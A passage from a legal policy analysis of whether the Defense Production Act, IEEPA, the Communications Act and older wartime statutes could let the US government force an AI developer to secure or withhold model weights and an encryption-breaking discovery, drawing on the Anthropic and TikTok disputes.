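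A demand for retraining would have been weaker, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Federal emergency and homeland security officials have taken the view that the act can force companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. Rozenshtein quotes Baker, who thinks Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it meant to grant one. The government could still point to the act's definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item.

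Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which fills procedural gaps and gives no independent power to compel production. The Pentagon would therefore start from a better position under the Defense Production Act, but a judge might still hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its own product.

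Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, was more skeptical of the whole threat and did not expect the government to win. He told Grantham-Philips that the government had never used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. Such an order could still be lawful without precedent, but the government would have to rely heavily on the act's broad wording, which courts have had little chance to interpret.

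The distinction between new terms and a new product only partly applies to secrecy, because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to supply more than it was willing to, while a government that wants secrecy would ask a company to supply less, or nothing. That government would have to show that Title I lets the President stop a company from supplying something even when the government does not need the supply for itself.

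### Can the government allocate something that copying does not use up?

Allocating something usually means dividing a limited supply. Aluminum that goes into an aircraft cannot also go into saucepans. But a developer can give the Pentagon a copy of a model's weights and still give copies to everyone else, without making the Pentagon's copy work any less well.

Commerce's current rules seem to exclude allocation in such a case. Under *Allocation Actions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, Commerce can issue allocation orders only when priority orders cannot secure enough of a material, service or facility for national defense, or would severely disrupt supplies to the ordinary economy for a prolonged period. *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), in the Federal Register, states the same policy and also ruled out using allocations to ration goods at the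 retail level.

The government could point out that the allocation clause in subsection (a) does not mention scarcity. Congress did require scarcity for control of the civilian market and for the energy power, which suggests that it did not mean the requirement to cover every allocation. Commerce could also rewrite its policy, but it would normally have to invite public comment first, which would be awkward if the change were meant to hide a particular discovery.

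Commerce's rules also allow allocation orders called directives, which can require a person to "take or refrain from taking certain actions". The rules' examples include stopping production of an item and prohibiting the use of selected materials or services. These powers weaken the argument, made by critics of the 2023 reporting order, that the DPA deals with production and not restriction. Bullock and colleagues called that argument legally dubious. Their 2024 review also rated Title I "reasonably likely" to play some part in licensing the creation or spread of AI models, but did not predict whether that use would hold up in court.

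Still, a restriction under Title I ordinarily serves production somewhere else, as when a factory stops making one item so that its metal or machines can go to another. Grantham-Philips lists past uses of the DPA that got supplies to people who might otherwise have gone without, including gas and electricity for California utilities, food and bottled water for Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, and baby formula during the 2022 shortage. Keeping model weights secret would not free any supplies for anyone.

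The government's best reply is that exclusive possession is itself scarce. An attack on encryption is worth far more to an American intelligence agency if rival agencies lack it, and publication permanently destroys that advantage. This is true, but it fits the statute poorly, because subsection (b) concerns the requirements of the national defense "for such material". A copy of the weights would meet the Pentagon's requirement for the model, but keeping the model from everyone else is a different kind of requirement.

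The objection is much weaker against orders allocating computing capacity, because a chip busy with one job cannot do another at the same time, and the government may need more chips than are available. This difference affects each of the hypothetical orders to the developer below.

### An order to serve only the government

Suppose Commerce sends the developer this order:

*From 4 January to 30 June 2027, the developer shall run its new model only for the Department of Defense and shall give no one else access to it.*

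The government has a strong case if the Pentagon needs all the computing capacity the developer can devote to the model. It could place a rated order for the full capacity, and other customers would have to wait. If priority orders were not enough, Commerce could issue a set-aside, which requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. Such an order would keep other customers from using the model as a side effect of a genuine purchase.

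The case weakens if the Pentagon needs less. If the developer can handle a million requests an hour and the Pentagon will send 300,000, a priority order puts those 300,000 first but leaves the developer free to sell the rest. The government cannot easily avoid this by ordering the full million, because the Code of Federal Regulations bars buyers from using rated orders to obtain more of an item than they need.

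Officials might then argue that exclusivity is one of the "conditions" on which the President allocates the service. The developer would answer that conditions on an allocation must relate to supplying the government. It could add that Commerce's rules call for equitable treatment of suppliers, and that an allocation order must not make anyone give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. The government might reply that an unreleased model has no market share to lose, but the developer would still give up all its expected sales while its rivals gave up none.

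The developer therefore has the better argument if the government seeks exclusivity for its own sake. Even if the government won, the order would provide only partial secrecy. Exclusive service would prevent outsiders from using the model on the developer's computers, but it wouldn't stop a researcher from publishing the encryption attack. The order would restrict an open release of the weights only because of the words "no one else access", which are also the hardest to justify as a supply requirement.

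### An order to secure the weights

An order on access controls might read:

*By 1 February 2027, the developer shall keep every copy of the weights on computers that block large outgoing transfers, require two officers to approve any new copy, and limit access to staff on a list that it gives the Secretary of Commerce.*

The government's best approach is to first sign a rated contract to use the model on sensitive Pentagon work. The Pentagon can then plausibly treat protecting the weights as part of the contract, because a thief who steals them could study the model for weaknesses and learn how to mislead it in military use. The Act's definition of services supports this argument because it includes efforts "incidental to" the use of a critical technology item. Since the developer already guards its weights in some way, it would struggle to claim that it does not perform security services.

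A purchase would also give the developer priority with suppliers. A company with a rated order must use rated orders to get what it needs from its suppliers, and those suppliers must do the same with theirs. The developer could move ahead of other buyers for the specialized hardware it needed to fill the order. If a cloud company hosted the weights, the developer could place a rated order with it for secure hosting.

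The developer's best reply is that the order covers too much. A contract to supply the Pentagon might justify strict controls on the Pentagon's copy and the systems that serve it, but it less obviously justifies controls on a research copy in another building. The government has a good answer, because all the copies are identical and a thief needs only the least protected one. That makes this order easier to defend than an order for exclusive service.

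If the developer offers every customer a standard security plan, it might invoke the rule on regular terms of sale to refuse a contract that demands more. Commerce could direct it to accept anyway. Rozenshtein's distinction between new terms and new products would then matter, because tighter storage looks like a new term for an existing service, while a demand to rebuild the developer's whole computing system might amount to a new product.

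The government's position is much weaker if it orders security measures without buying or allocating anything. The words "upon such conditions" describe how the President may allocate something. If the government takes no computing time, places no contract and assigns the model to nobody, there is no allocation to attach conditions to. Officials could call the order a directive and cite the protection of critical infrastructure, but that would turn Title I into a general power to regulate corporate security. The developer therefore has the better argument against a free-standing security rule, although the government has the better argument for controls connected to a real defense contract.

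### An order not to publish or describe the model

The order that the President most wants in the running example would read:

*From 4 January to 30 June 2027, the developer shall not publish, release or describe the model or its method for breaking encryption.*

Supporters of this use of the Act would point out that "materials" include some technical information, that the President may allocate materials to whatever extent seems necessary, and that a directive can require a company to refrain from an action. On this reading, Commerce would assign the information only to the developer and cleared officials. The order would give start and end dates for each required action, as the rules for allocation orders require. Commerce could also send the order straight to the company instead of publishing it in the Federal Register, where it might alert attackers.

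The developer has the better argument at almost every step. The encryption attack isn't technical information ancillary to the use of a product, and publishing it would not deprive the armed forces of it. Commerce's rules reserve allocation for supply problems, and the order doesn't solve one. Congress also knew how to restrict disclosure, since it wrote a confidentiality clause into section 705 of the DPA, but it put nothing similar in Title I.

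The government would have a somewhat stronger case if it limited the order to the weights. Releasing weights to the public looks like distributing a product, and an order to stop distributing a product at least resembles those that Commerce's rules contemplate. But a complete ban on release would come close to controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. For such control, the Commerce Secretary would have to find in writing that the weights were scarce and that the defense need for them could not otherwise be met without serious civilian hardship, and the President would have to approve the finding. The developer could undermine the case for that finding by offering the Pentagon a copy of the weights.

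Officials might instead try to obtain silence by contract. They could place a rated order for further research on the attack, with a confidentiality clause, and perhaps classify the new results because the government would own or control them. This might work if the developer already sold that kind of research. If it did not, it could refuse the order on the ground that it does not provide that service, until Commerce directed it to accept. The contract would also do little about the original discovery, which the developer made before the order.

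This order is the weakest of the three under Title I, even before a court considers free speech or the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear authorization from Congress for claims of vast executive power. The government's case is especially weak for banning descriptions of the attack. A ban on releasing the weights has a little more support in the statute's text, though probably not enough.

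### Penalties, protection and pressure

A legally weak order could still affect what a company does. Anyone who willfully disobeys a valid Title I order risks the $10,000 fine and year in prison described earlier. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the risk of prison could deter an executive from approving publication. Section 706 of the Defense Production Act also lets the President ask a court to stop a person who "is about to" violate the act. For secrecy, this is more useful than a later prosecution because publication can't be undone.

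If the Pentagon had issued an order in February 2026, Rozenshtein wrote, citing Bullock, Anthropic would most likely have complied under protest and immediately asked a court for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. Anthropic would have had to let the military use Claude in ways the company opposed while the case went on, whereas a developer under a secrecy order would only have to wait. But that delay may be most of what the government wants. If banks and hospitals need six months to replace vulnerable encryption, a six-month lawsuit could give the government enough time even if it eventually loses.

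Section 707 protects a person from damages or penalties for an act or failure to act that results directly or indirectly from complying with a DPA rule, regulation or order. The protection remains even if a court later finds the order invalid. Suppose the hypothetical developer has promised a foreign customer access to the new model in March, and an order makes it withhold the model until July. If the customer sued for damages in an American court, the developer could raise section 707 as a defense.

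The section does not promise to compensate the developer for lost sales, and a foreign court might not apply it. It also refers to compliance with a "rule, regulation, or order", so a company that delays a release after an informal warning has a weaker claim to protection than one with a written order. A cautious general counsel might therefore ask the government to put its demand in writing, even if the company intends to obey.

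Officials may prefer to threaten an order rather than issue one. Baker observes, in a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, that the mere availability of a power can give the government enough leverage to get its way through consultation. A threat takes little effort, and officials do not have to choose a legal theory or defend it before a judge. They can also combine it with other pressures, such as the loss of contracts. Anthropic's refusal shows that threats do not always work, at least when a company has publicly committed to the position that officials want it to abandon.

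A dispute at the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026 shows that officials might use such leverage for purposes far removed from production. Pentagon leaders considered using the DPA to press Nvidia's board to rehire Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to a Washington Post report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. The act gives the President no power to choose a company's chief executive, but an administration official told The Washington Post that the government could use it to make Nvidia shift production to less profitable military work. A Pentagon official denied that the discussions took place. Huang did return, but the article attributes his return to personal involvement by Trump and Vice President JD Vance, so the episode is not evidence that a DPA threat brought him back.

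A threat may work better for secrecy than it did against Anthropic's usage policy. The hypothetical developer could postpone publication without changing its product or publicly giving up a principle, and it might share some of the government's worries about the attack. It could tell customers the new model needed more testing. Outsiders would have no order to examine and might not know the government had asked for the delay.

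## Can emergency powers over foreign commerce restrict model weights?

Title I of the DPA helps the President little when the government wants to stop a release and has nothing to buy. IEEPA looks better suited, because Congress wrote it to stop transactions. Under 50 U.S.C. § 1702, the President may "direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" many kinds of dealings in property, including its use, transfer and export. Such an order does not require a government contract, a shortage or a delivery date.

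The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a foreign element in both the threat behind the emergency and the property the order covers. With some exceptions, the Act also does not allow the President to restrict the import or export of information.

### An emergency with a foreign source

Under section 1701 of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The hypothetical developer's encryption attack doesn't obviously qualify, because an American company's model discovered it while running on American servers. A government lawyer would therefore describe the threat as the foreign intelligence services and criminal groups that would use the attack against banks and hospitals. That description is plausible, and courts have rarely questioned a president's judgment that a threat is unusual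 and extraordinary. The developer could reply that its own publication would be the immediate cause of the danger, but the statute requires only that a substantial part of the source be foreign.

The President has to declare a new emergency publicly, and a proclamation about broken encryption would alert the people the President is worried about, so the lawyer would prefer to use an existing emergency. In April 2015 President Obama declared one over malicious cyber activities directed from abroad, and later presidents have renewed it. But section 1701 allows the President to use these powers only against the declared threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration. The 2015 emergency would fit an order to protect the weights from foreign hackers well, but it would be a poor fit for an order to stop an American company from publishing mathematics.

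Another candidate is Executive Order 13873 of 2019, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information technology. A break in widely used encryption is such a weakness. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the order was aimed at imports, not exports, and under it, agencies determine which countries or persons are adversaries. It suits a ban on foreign equipment in American networks better than a ban on an American product.

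### Who has an interest in the weights?

IEEPA covers property only if a foreigner has "any interest" in it, which is a separate requirement from the foreign threat. A foreign spy agency that plans to steal the weights is a threat, but it has no interest in files it has not taken. If it did steal them, the President could forbid Americans to deal in the stolen copy, but by then it would be too late to keep the model secret.

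The government has a better argument that the developer's foreign shareholders have an interest in the weights. Under ordinary company law, the company alone owns its assets, so a Norwegian pension fund with 2 percent of the stock has no property right in the weights. The government would answer that courts have read "any interest" broadly. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld a freeze on the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, reasoning that beneficial interests mattered more than legal title. Treasury's standard sanctions regulations also define property to include future and contingent interests.

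Still, a charity that officials suspected of financing terrorism abroad is very different from a company with some foreign investors. If a 2 percent stake were enough, IEEPA would cover the internal affairs of nearly every company on the American stock market. Congress chose not to go that far in 1977, when it left out the power over purely domestic transactions that presidents had held under the older wartime law. A court would take the shareholder theory more seriously if the foreign investors controlled the developer or had a contractual right to a copy of the model.

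Foreign customers have an interest in whatever their contracts promise them. The hypothetical developer's overseas customers pay to use its older models, so the President could restrict that service. They do not yet have an interest in the new model, but they would acquire one once the developer agreed to sell it to them. The President could prohibit that sale in advance.

### Four ways to share the weights

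Sending the weights abroad is the easiest act to restrict. If the developer sells a copy to a bank in Singapore, the buyer acquires an interest under the contract, and section 1702 expressly covers transfers and exports. The President could forbid the sale or license it on the condition that the buyer keep the files on well-guarded servers. Sending the weights to a server the developer rents in Singapore is a little harder to restrict because the developer still owns the copy, but the foreign hosting company has an interest in the hosting contract.

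Giving a foreign employee access is less straightforward. A Canadian researcher who opens the weights at an office in California does not own them, and the files never leave the country. The government could instead rely on her employment contract, in which she plainly has an interest. A Justice Department rule issued under IEEPA in January 2025 took a similar approach. It restricts access to bulk sensitive data about Americans by people and companies tied to China, Russia and four other countries, and it covers employment agreements as well as sales. An employer that meets federal security requirements may still enter into a restricted agreement.

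That is the nearest IEEPA precedent for compulsory access controls on weights. But the Justice Department's rule generally doesn't treat a foreigner living in the United States as a restricted person unless the department has designated them, so an order against the Canadian researcher would go further.

It might also be self-defeating. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to bar Anthropic from providing its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a license to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warned that even a control limited to the weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. The hypothetical developer would face the same difficulty if its foreign staff understood the encryption attack best.

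Posting the weights openly creates a different problem for the government. Because anyone in the world could download them, officials could call the posting an export to every country and treat each foreign download as an acquisition by a foreign national. But no foreigner has acquired anything when the company uploads the files to an American server, so the government would have to rely on foreign interests that arise later. Blocking the upload would also stop American downloads. An order requiring the developer to block foreign internet addresses would stay closer to the statute but achieve little, because any American who downloaded the files could repost them.

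IEEPA applies least to sharing the weights with another US firm. If both companies and the staff involved are American, the only foreign element may be the shareholders. The government could argue that it needs to regulate domestic copies because any of them might later go abroad. By that logic, though, almost any valuable technology would come under emergency control before anyone tried to export it.

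The President could get around part of this difficulty with a license. Bullock and colleagues suggest that, if courts resolved the legal doubts in the government's favor, officials could require American laboratories to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. An order could apply the same method to security by forbidding all foreign sales of the new model, then licensing them for a developer that limits access to every copy of its weights, including copies in the United States. A company that earned a third of its revenue overseas would have good reason to accept, but it could refuse if it were willing to give up foreign business.

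### Demanding records

Under a separate power in section 1702(a)(2) of IEEPA, the President may require anyone to keep full records of a covered transaction and report on it under oath, before, during or after it takes place. Officials may also demand related contracts, letters and other papers. The power extends to property in which a foreigner used to have an interest, so a company could not avoid an inquiry by buying out its foreign investors.

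The hypothetical developer would have to disclose who its foreign investors and customers are, what they have bought, and probably which foreign employees can access the weights. Officials would find it harder to obtain the company's test results on encryption, which record no dealings with foreigners, but they could argue that they need the results to enforce a restriction on exporting the model. Section 705 of the DPA would be simpler to use because it requires no foreign link and no declared emergency.

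When Congress passed IEEPA in 1977, it also left out the wartime law's power to seize records. Officials can use the act to order a company to produce its records, but the act does not authorize them to take the files from its servers.

### The exemptions, and how courts applied them to TikTok and WeChat

Section 1702(b) lists things that the President may not "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly". Two of these exemptions matter for AI, one for personal communications that do not involve a transfer of anything of value, and one for imports and exports of information and informational materials.

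Congress added the second exemption in 1988 through the Berman Amendment. The original wording, which CustomsMobile reproduces, covered publications, films, photographs, tapes and "other informational materials". Treasury read it narrowly, and in 1990 a federal court in New York accepted the department's view that a live television broadcast from Cuba fell outside the exemption because it was not a tangible object. In 1994 Congress widened the text to cover "any information or informational materials", whatever the format or medium of transmission, and added compact disks, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds to the examples.

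The exemption's main test on modern technology came in 2020. That August, President Trump used IEEPA against the Chinese-owned video app TikTok and messaging app WeChat. The Commerce Department then listed the transactions it would prohibit, beginning with downloads and updates from American app stores. Two district courts temporarily blocked the TikTok restrictions. Two sanctions lawyers at Steptoe, quoted on LexBlog, called the litigation arguably the most important legal development in years of US efforts to regulate global technology.

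Judge Carl Nichols in Washington ruled for TikTok in September and again in December. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings with a Chinese company, not the videos. Nichols answered that the purpose and effect of the ban were to stop Americans from sharing content, much of which was informational material, so the ban regulated that material at least indirectly. The government also argued that users' messages had economic value for TikTok and therefore fell outside the exemption for personal communications. He rejected this too, because nearly every message sent through a commercial service has some economic value to the provider.

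In Philadelphia, Judge Wendy Beetlestone ruled for three people who made their living from TikTok videos, also finding that the restrictions probably violated the exemption for informational materials.

In the WeChat case, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco blocked the restrictions because they raised serious First Amendment questions, since many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for the app. Because her ruling was based on freedom of speech, it gives less guidance on the wording of IEEPA.

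All these rulings were preliminary, and President Biden revoked the two orders in June 2021 before an appeals court had decided any of the cases. In 2024 Congress passed a new statute on TikTok, which was not subject to IEEPA's exemptions.

The hypothetical developer could rely on the TikTok decisions. A paper describing the encryption attack is a publication, the first example on the statutory list. If the President prohibited the developer from sending it to a foreign journal, the order would regulate informational material directly. If the President instead made silence a condition of a license to sell the model abroad, the developer could argue that this was indirect regulation. The personal communications exemption might also protect a researcher who described the attack to a colleague abroad without payment. It would be much less help to someone who emailed the weights, which might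 have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

The government has relied on the Berman Amendment's exemption in its own defense. In a lawsuit over sanctions, *Governments Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) cited the amendment as one reason why a ban on providing "services" to sanctioned people probably did not cover what the plaintiffs wanted to do. A government lawyer who argued for a narrow exemption in an AI case would have to explain that earlier position.

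### Are weights informational materials?

No court has settled this question. Bullock and colleagues consider it uncertain whether the exemptions cover a transfer of weights overseas. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June 2026 over that month's export order and, according to Harvard Law Review, made the related argument that the models are informational materials. Commerce had based the order on export law, but Legion claimed that the order also exceeded IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

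A developer arguing that weights are exempt would begin with the words "any information". Weights are numbers in a file, and the exemption applies regardless of format. Its list of examples is expressly incomplete and includes CD-ROMs, which in 1994 carried software as well as encyclopedias. Researchers also publish weights much as they publish data, so that others can check their results and build on them.

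The exemption has an exception that keeps some export-controlled items within the President's power, which gives the developer another argument. Export controls apply mainly to goods and technical knowledge, so Congress would have had little reason to write the exception if "information" meant only things like novels and newspapers.

The government would point out that nearly everything on the list conveys something to a person who reads, watches or hears it, whereas people don't read weights. Bullock and colleagues describe a similar argument about free speech, that weights are purely functional because they tell a computer what to do and humans cannot interpret them. The Justice Department's 2025 data rule makes this distinction by limiting informational materials to expressive material and excluding technical or functional data. Treasury's Iran sanctions regulations likewise do not apply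 the exemption to exports of software covered by the export control regulations.

These definitions show how agencies would defend an order, but they carry less weight since the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes in 2024. Judges must now find the best reading themselves. The statutory text seems to favor the developer somewhat, especially if the developer posts the weights for free alongside a research paper. A private sale to a foreign company that wants to run the model looks more like the sale of a product, although the exemption covers both commercial and noncommercial exports.

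Access to a running model is easier to restrict than its weights. Treasury has long limited the exemption to works that already exist at the time of the transaction, which excludes material made to order. Finished weights meet that test, but answers a model has yet to write for a foreign customer do not, so the government could treat a subscription as a service. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review. An order to stop serving foreign customers may therefore have a firmer legal basis under IEEPA than an order against publishing the weights, even though publication would give many more people access to the model.

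Two exceptions could remove an export from the exemption. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1702*, they cover items controlled under sections 4604 or 4605 of title 50, and material whose disclosure the espionage laws prohibit. The first is now awkward to apply because sections 4604 and 4605 belonged to the Export Administration Act of 1979, and Congress repealed them in 2018 when it replaced most of that act with the Export Control Reform Act. The government would argue that the reference now means the replacement law. The developer could answer that Congress could have updated the reference but did not.

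Even on the government's reading, the exception applies only if export law already controls the weights. The Biden administration created an entry for weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. Commerce could still impose a license requirement on one company by letter, as it did with Anthropic, but that letter would itself restrict exports, so the government would have less need of IEEPA. The exception also applies only to exports, so it would not help officials block weights from entering the country.

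The espionage exception gives the government little help here. It would help most if the encryption attack counted as information relating to the national defense, which the espionage laws forbid people to give to anyone not entitled to receive it. But courts have generally limited that phrase to information the government has closely held, and the developer discovered the attack through its own research. Nichols also refused to apply the exception to TikTok's videos, although a method of breaking bank encryption would be a much stronger case for it than ordinary videos were.

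### What the government has tried so far

The only detailed attempt to regulate AI training under IEEPA was a rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024 for American cloud companies that rent out computing power. Bullock and colleagues describe two main requirements. Providers would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers, keep information about them, and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have to report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in training a powerful model that could be used in malicious cyber activity.

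The proposal drew less criticism than the DPA reporting requirement. Bullock and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the President's greater authority over dealings with foreigners, bipartisan concern about China, and a similar order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. That order directed Commerce to make cloud providers identify foreign customers.

Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. The revocation withdrew the instruction to collect reports on training runs but left Trump's own 2021 order in place. Commerce could finish the customer identification part of the rule under the 2021 order, but it would probably need a new instruction to require the training reports.

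The hypothetical developer would not have had to report training its own model under the proposal, because it is an American company. If it rented computing power from an American provider, the provider would not have had to treat it as a foreign customer. The rule would have helped the government find foreign developers who used American machines, but officials would not have learned about an American company's discovery through it.

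Commerce used export law for its June 2026 order against Anthropic. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that the company concluded it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June. An essay in Harvard Law Review judged IEEPA an even shakier basis for the government, because the statute exempts informational materials and the 2019 emergency fits poorly. The essay also noted that Treasury has no direct equivalent of the letters Commerce can use to impose a license requirement on one company. That last problem may be easier to solve, since section 1702 lets the President act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise".

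The availability of export law could weaken an IEEPA order. A proposal on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, is that courts should presume against finding new powers in a broad emergency statute when a more specific law would ordinarily apply. Courts have not adopted that presumption as a general rule, but it is consistent with the Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs (edited version in Barnett and Blackman, 2026).

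Officials have also considered using IEEPA against Chinese developers. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored near the top of industry tests and was much cheaper than comparable American models. American officials accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, in this case those of Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that officials also floated an IEEPA emergency that would restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models.

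Presidential sanctions on Moonshot itself would be less vulnerable to legal challenge than a ban on downloading Kimi K3. Sanctions would easily satisfy the requirement of a foreign interest, and could stop Americans from paying for Moonshot's services. But Moonshot released the weights free of charge on 27 July, so an American who downloads them is importing a published file. If weights are informational materials, the exemption protects that import, and the exception for export controls does not apply.

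Just Security reports that 179 AI companies, later joined by OpenAI, Google and others, also objected on policy grounds, urging the administration not to restrict Chinese models with openly available weights. The article argues that companies alleging intellectual property theft should go to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing products.

By November the administration was looking at a milder measure. A Reuters report carried by ChinaTechNews.com, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), described a plan to make American companies publicly disclose which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for example, would have to post on its website that its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The aim was to discourage use of Chinese models without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea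 had much support within the administration.

None of these measures would have made an American developer keep its own model secret. But sanctions for distillation could give a developer some indirect protection by deterring foreign rivals from copying its model through ordinary customer accounts.

### Penalties and protection

A company faces much heavier penalties for violating IEEPA than for violating the DPA. Under the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2010), a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The law also punishes attempts and conspiracies, so an engineer who prepared a forbidden upload could face prosecution even if the company stopped it in time.

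The government can impose a civil penalty without proving that the violation was willful. The maximum is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount, whichever is greater. The fixed amount was originally $250,000, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $377,700 by January 2025. If the hypothetical developer sold access to a foreign customer for $40 million in breach of an order, it could owe $80 million. A free release of the weights has no sale price to double, so the fixed amount might apply, although officials could try to count many downloads as separate violations. The threat of prison would probably do more than the civil penalty to deter executives from publishing the weights. In 2024 Congress extended the time limit for enforcement from five years to ten.

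IEEPA gives some protection to people who comply with it, much as section 707 of the DPA does. Under section 1702(a)(3), a court cannot hold a person liable for anything they do or fail to do in good faith in reliance on IEEPA.

### The wartime communications power

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President take control of communications equipment, so it might seem to offer a way around IEEPA's exemptions. Under subsection (c), a President who proclaims a war or national emergency may shut down radio stations and certain electronic devices, or have the government use or control them. Those devices must be able to emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and be suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles.

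The reference to navigation dates from 1951, when officials feared that Soviet bombers could find American cities by homing in on radio signals. Many computers emit radiation in the range the definition covers, and Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that it could arguably include most of the machines used to train and run AI. But they doubt that courts would apply it to AI systems, and they consider the power unlikely to be used. It would be odd to call processors in a data center navigational aids, and some servers might fall outside the definition because they send and receive data through optical fiber.

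Subsection (d) covers facilities for wire communication, so it seems to fit the modern internet better. But it requires a proclaimed state or threat of war involving the United States, and a company's plan to publish research would not normally amount to either.

Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, considered whether IEEPA or the Communications Act could authorize compulsory government review of American models, and concluded that courts would likely reject so broad a reading of either law. A secrecy order under section 606 would face a further difficulty, because the section gives the President power over equipment, not over what people know. If the President closed the data center that held the hypothetical developer's weights, the company could not serve or upload the model from there, but its researchers could still write out the encryption attack from memory and send it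 to a journal.

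## Have emergency trade powers controlled technical information before?

IEEPA descends from a wartime law that covered letters, maps and inventions as well as money. Since 1917, presidents have regularly used that law and its successors to control technical information that leaves the country or reaches foreigners. They have seldom tried to control what Americans tell each other, and most exceptions were in wartime.

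### The Trading with the Enemy Act

Congress passed the *Trading with the Enemy Act* (1917) six months after the United States went to war with Germany. Section 3(c) made it illegal to send abroad any letter, book, map, plan or other message meant for an enemy or an enemy's ally without first showing it to the government and getting permission. Section 3(d) went further, letting the President have officials censor mail, cables and radio messages between the United States and any foreign country he named, even a friendly one, if he thought public safety demanded it. The Act also made it a crime to use a code to hide a message's meaning from the censor.

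If the President had reasonable cause to believe that someone was about to violate section 3, section 5 let him delay the act for up to 90 days while he investigated. But section 3 covered only dealings with enemies and messages crossing the border, so he could not have used this power to stop the hypothetical developer from presenting the encryption attack at a conference in Chicago.

One clause, section 10(i), did apply to secrets inside the country. If publishing an invention through a patent might harm public safety or help the enemy, the President could order the inventor to keep it secret and withhold the patent until the end of the war. An inventor who published anyway could lose the right to a patent, and the act also made it a crime to disobey a presidential order. An inventor who obeyed and offered the invention to the government could later sue for compensation for its use, but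 only if the patent was granted.

President Wilson's *Executive Order No. 2729–A* (1917), issued six days after the act became law, divided these powers among several agencies and gave the Federal Trade Commission the power over secret inventions. The act's clause on those inventions was still in the U.S. Code in 2015. Even in wartime, it would be of limited use against the hypothetical developer, because it concerns inventions for which someone has applied for a patent and the developer plans to publish a paper.

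The act also regulated domestic publishing, though not of technical information. Section 19 required anyone who printed news or comment about the government or the war in a foreign language to file a translation with the local postmaster, unless the President had granted a permit. This was an exception to the general pattern, but Congress wrote it expressly and for one war, so it gives little support to a president claiming a similar power under general language about trade.

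### Wartime censorship in the 1940s

Congress gave President Roosevelt almost the same power over foreign communications in December 1941, after the attack on Pearl Harbor. He created an Office of Censorship and chose Byron Price, a news editor at the Associated Press, to run it. Inspection was compulsory for anyone sending a message abroad, and at its peak the office employed more than 10,000 people to open mail, read cables and listen to telephone calls that crossed the border.

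Inside the country, Price relied on cooperation. In January 1942 his office issued a code that asked newspapers and broadcasters not to report things like troop movements, ship positions and details of new weapons. He had no power to punish an editor who ignored it. In June 1943 he asked editors not to mention atomic energy or uranium, and most complied for the next two years, although few knew why he had asked.

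A newspaper that refused to cooperate could still face prosecution under the espionage laws. In June 1942 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the Navy had known the Japanese fleet's plans before the Battle of Midway. The story nearly revealed that American codebreakers were reading Japanese messages. The Justice Department took the case to a grand jury, but the Navy would not tell the jurors why the story was so damaging, because explaining would have disclosed the secret. The grand jury declined to indict. A government that prosecuted the hypothetical developer over a broken cipher might have the same problem.

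Scientists had begun to keep secrets before the United States entered World War II. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to withhold results on nuclear fission, but the effort collapsed after a team in Paris published theirs. In 1940 another physicist, Gregory Breit, organized a committee to which American journals sent papers on fission, and authors agreed to delay publication. The government later imposed much stricter secrecy on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. It didn't need trade law to do this because it was paying for the work and could set the terms of employment.

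### How export controls came to depend on emergencies

In peacetime, the government has controlled technical information mainly through export law. *Presentation on Deemed Export Controls*, from COGR, an association of research universities, dates federal limits on exporting goods and technology to at least the 1940s. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country.

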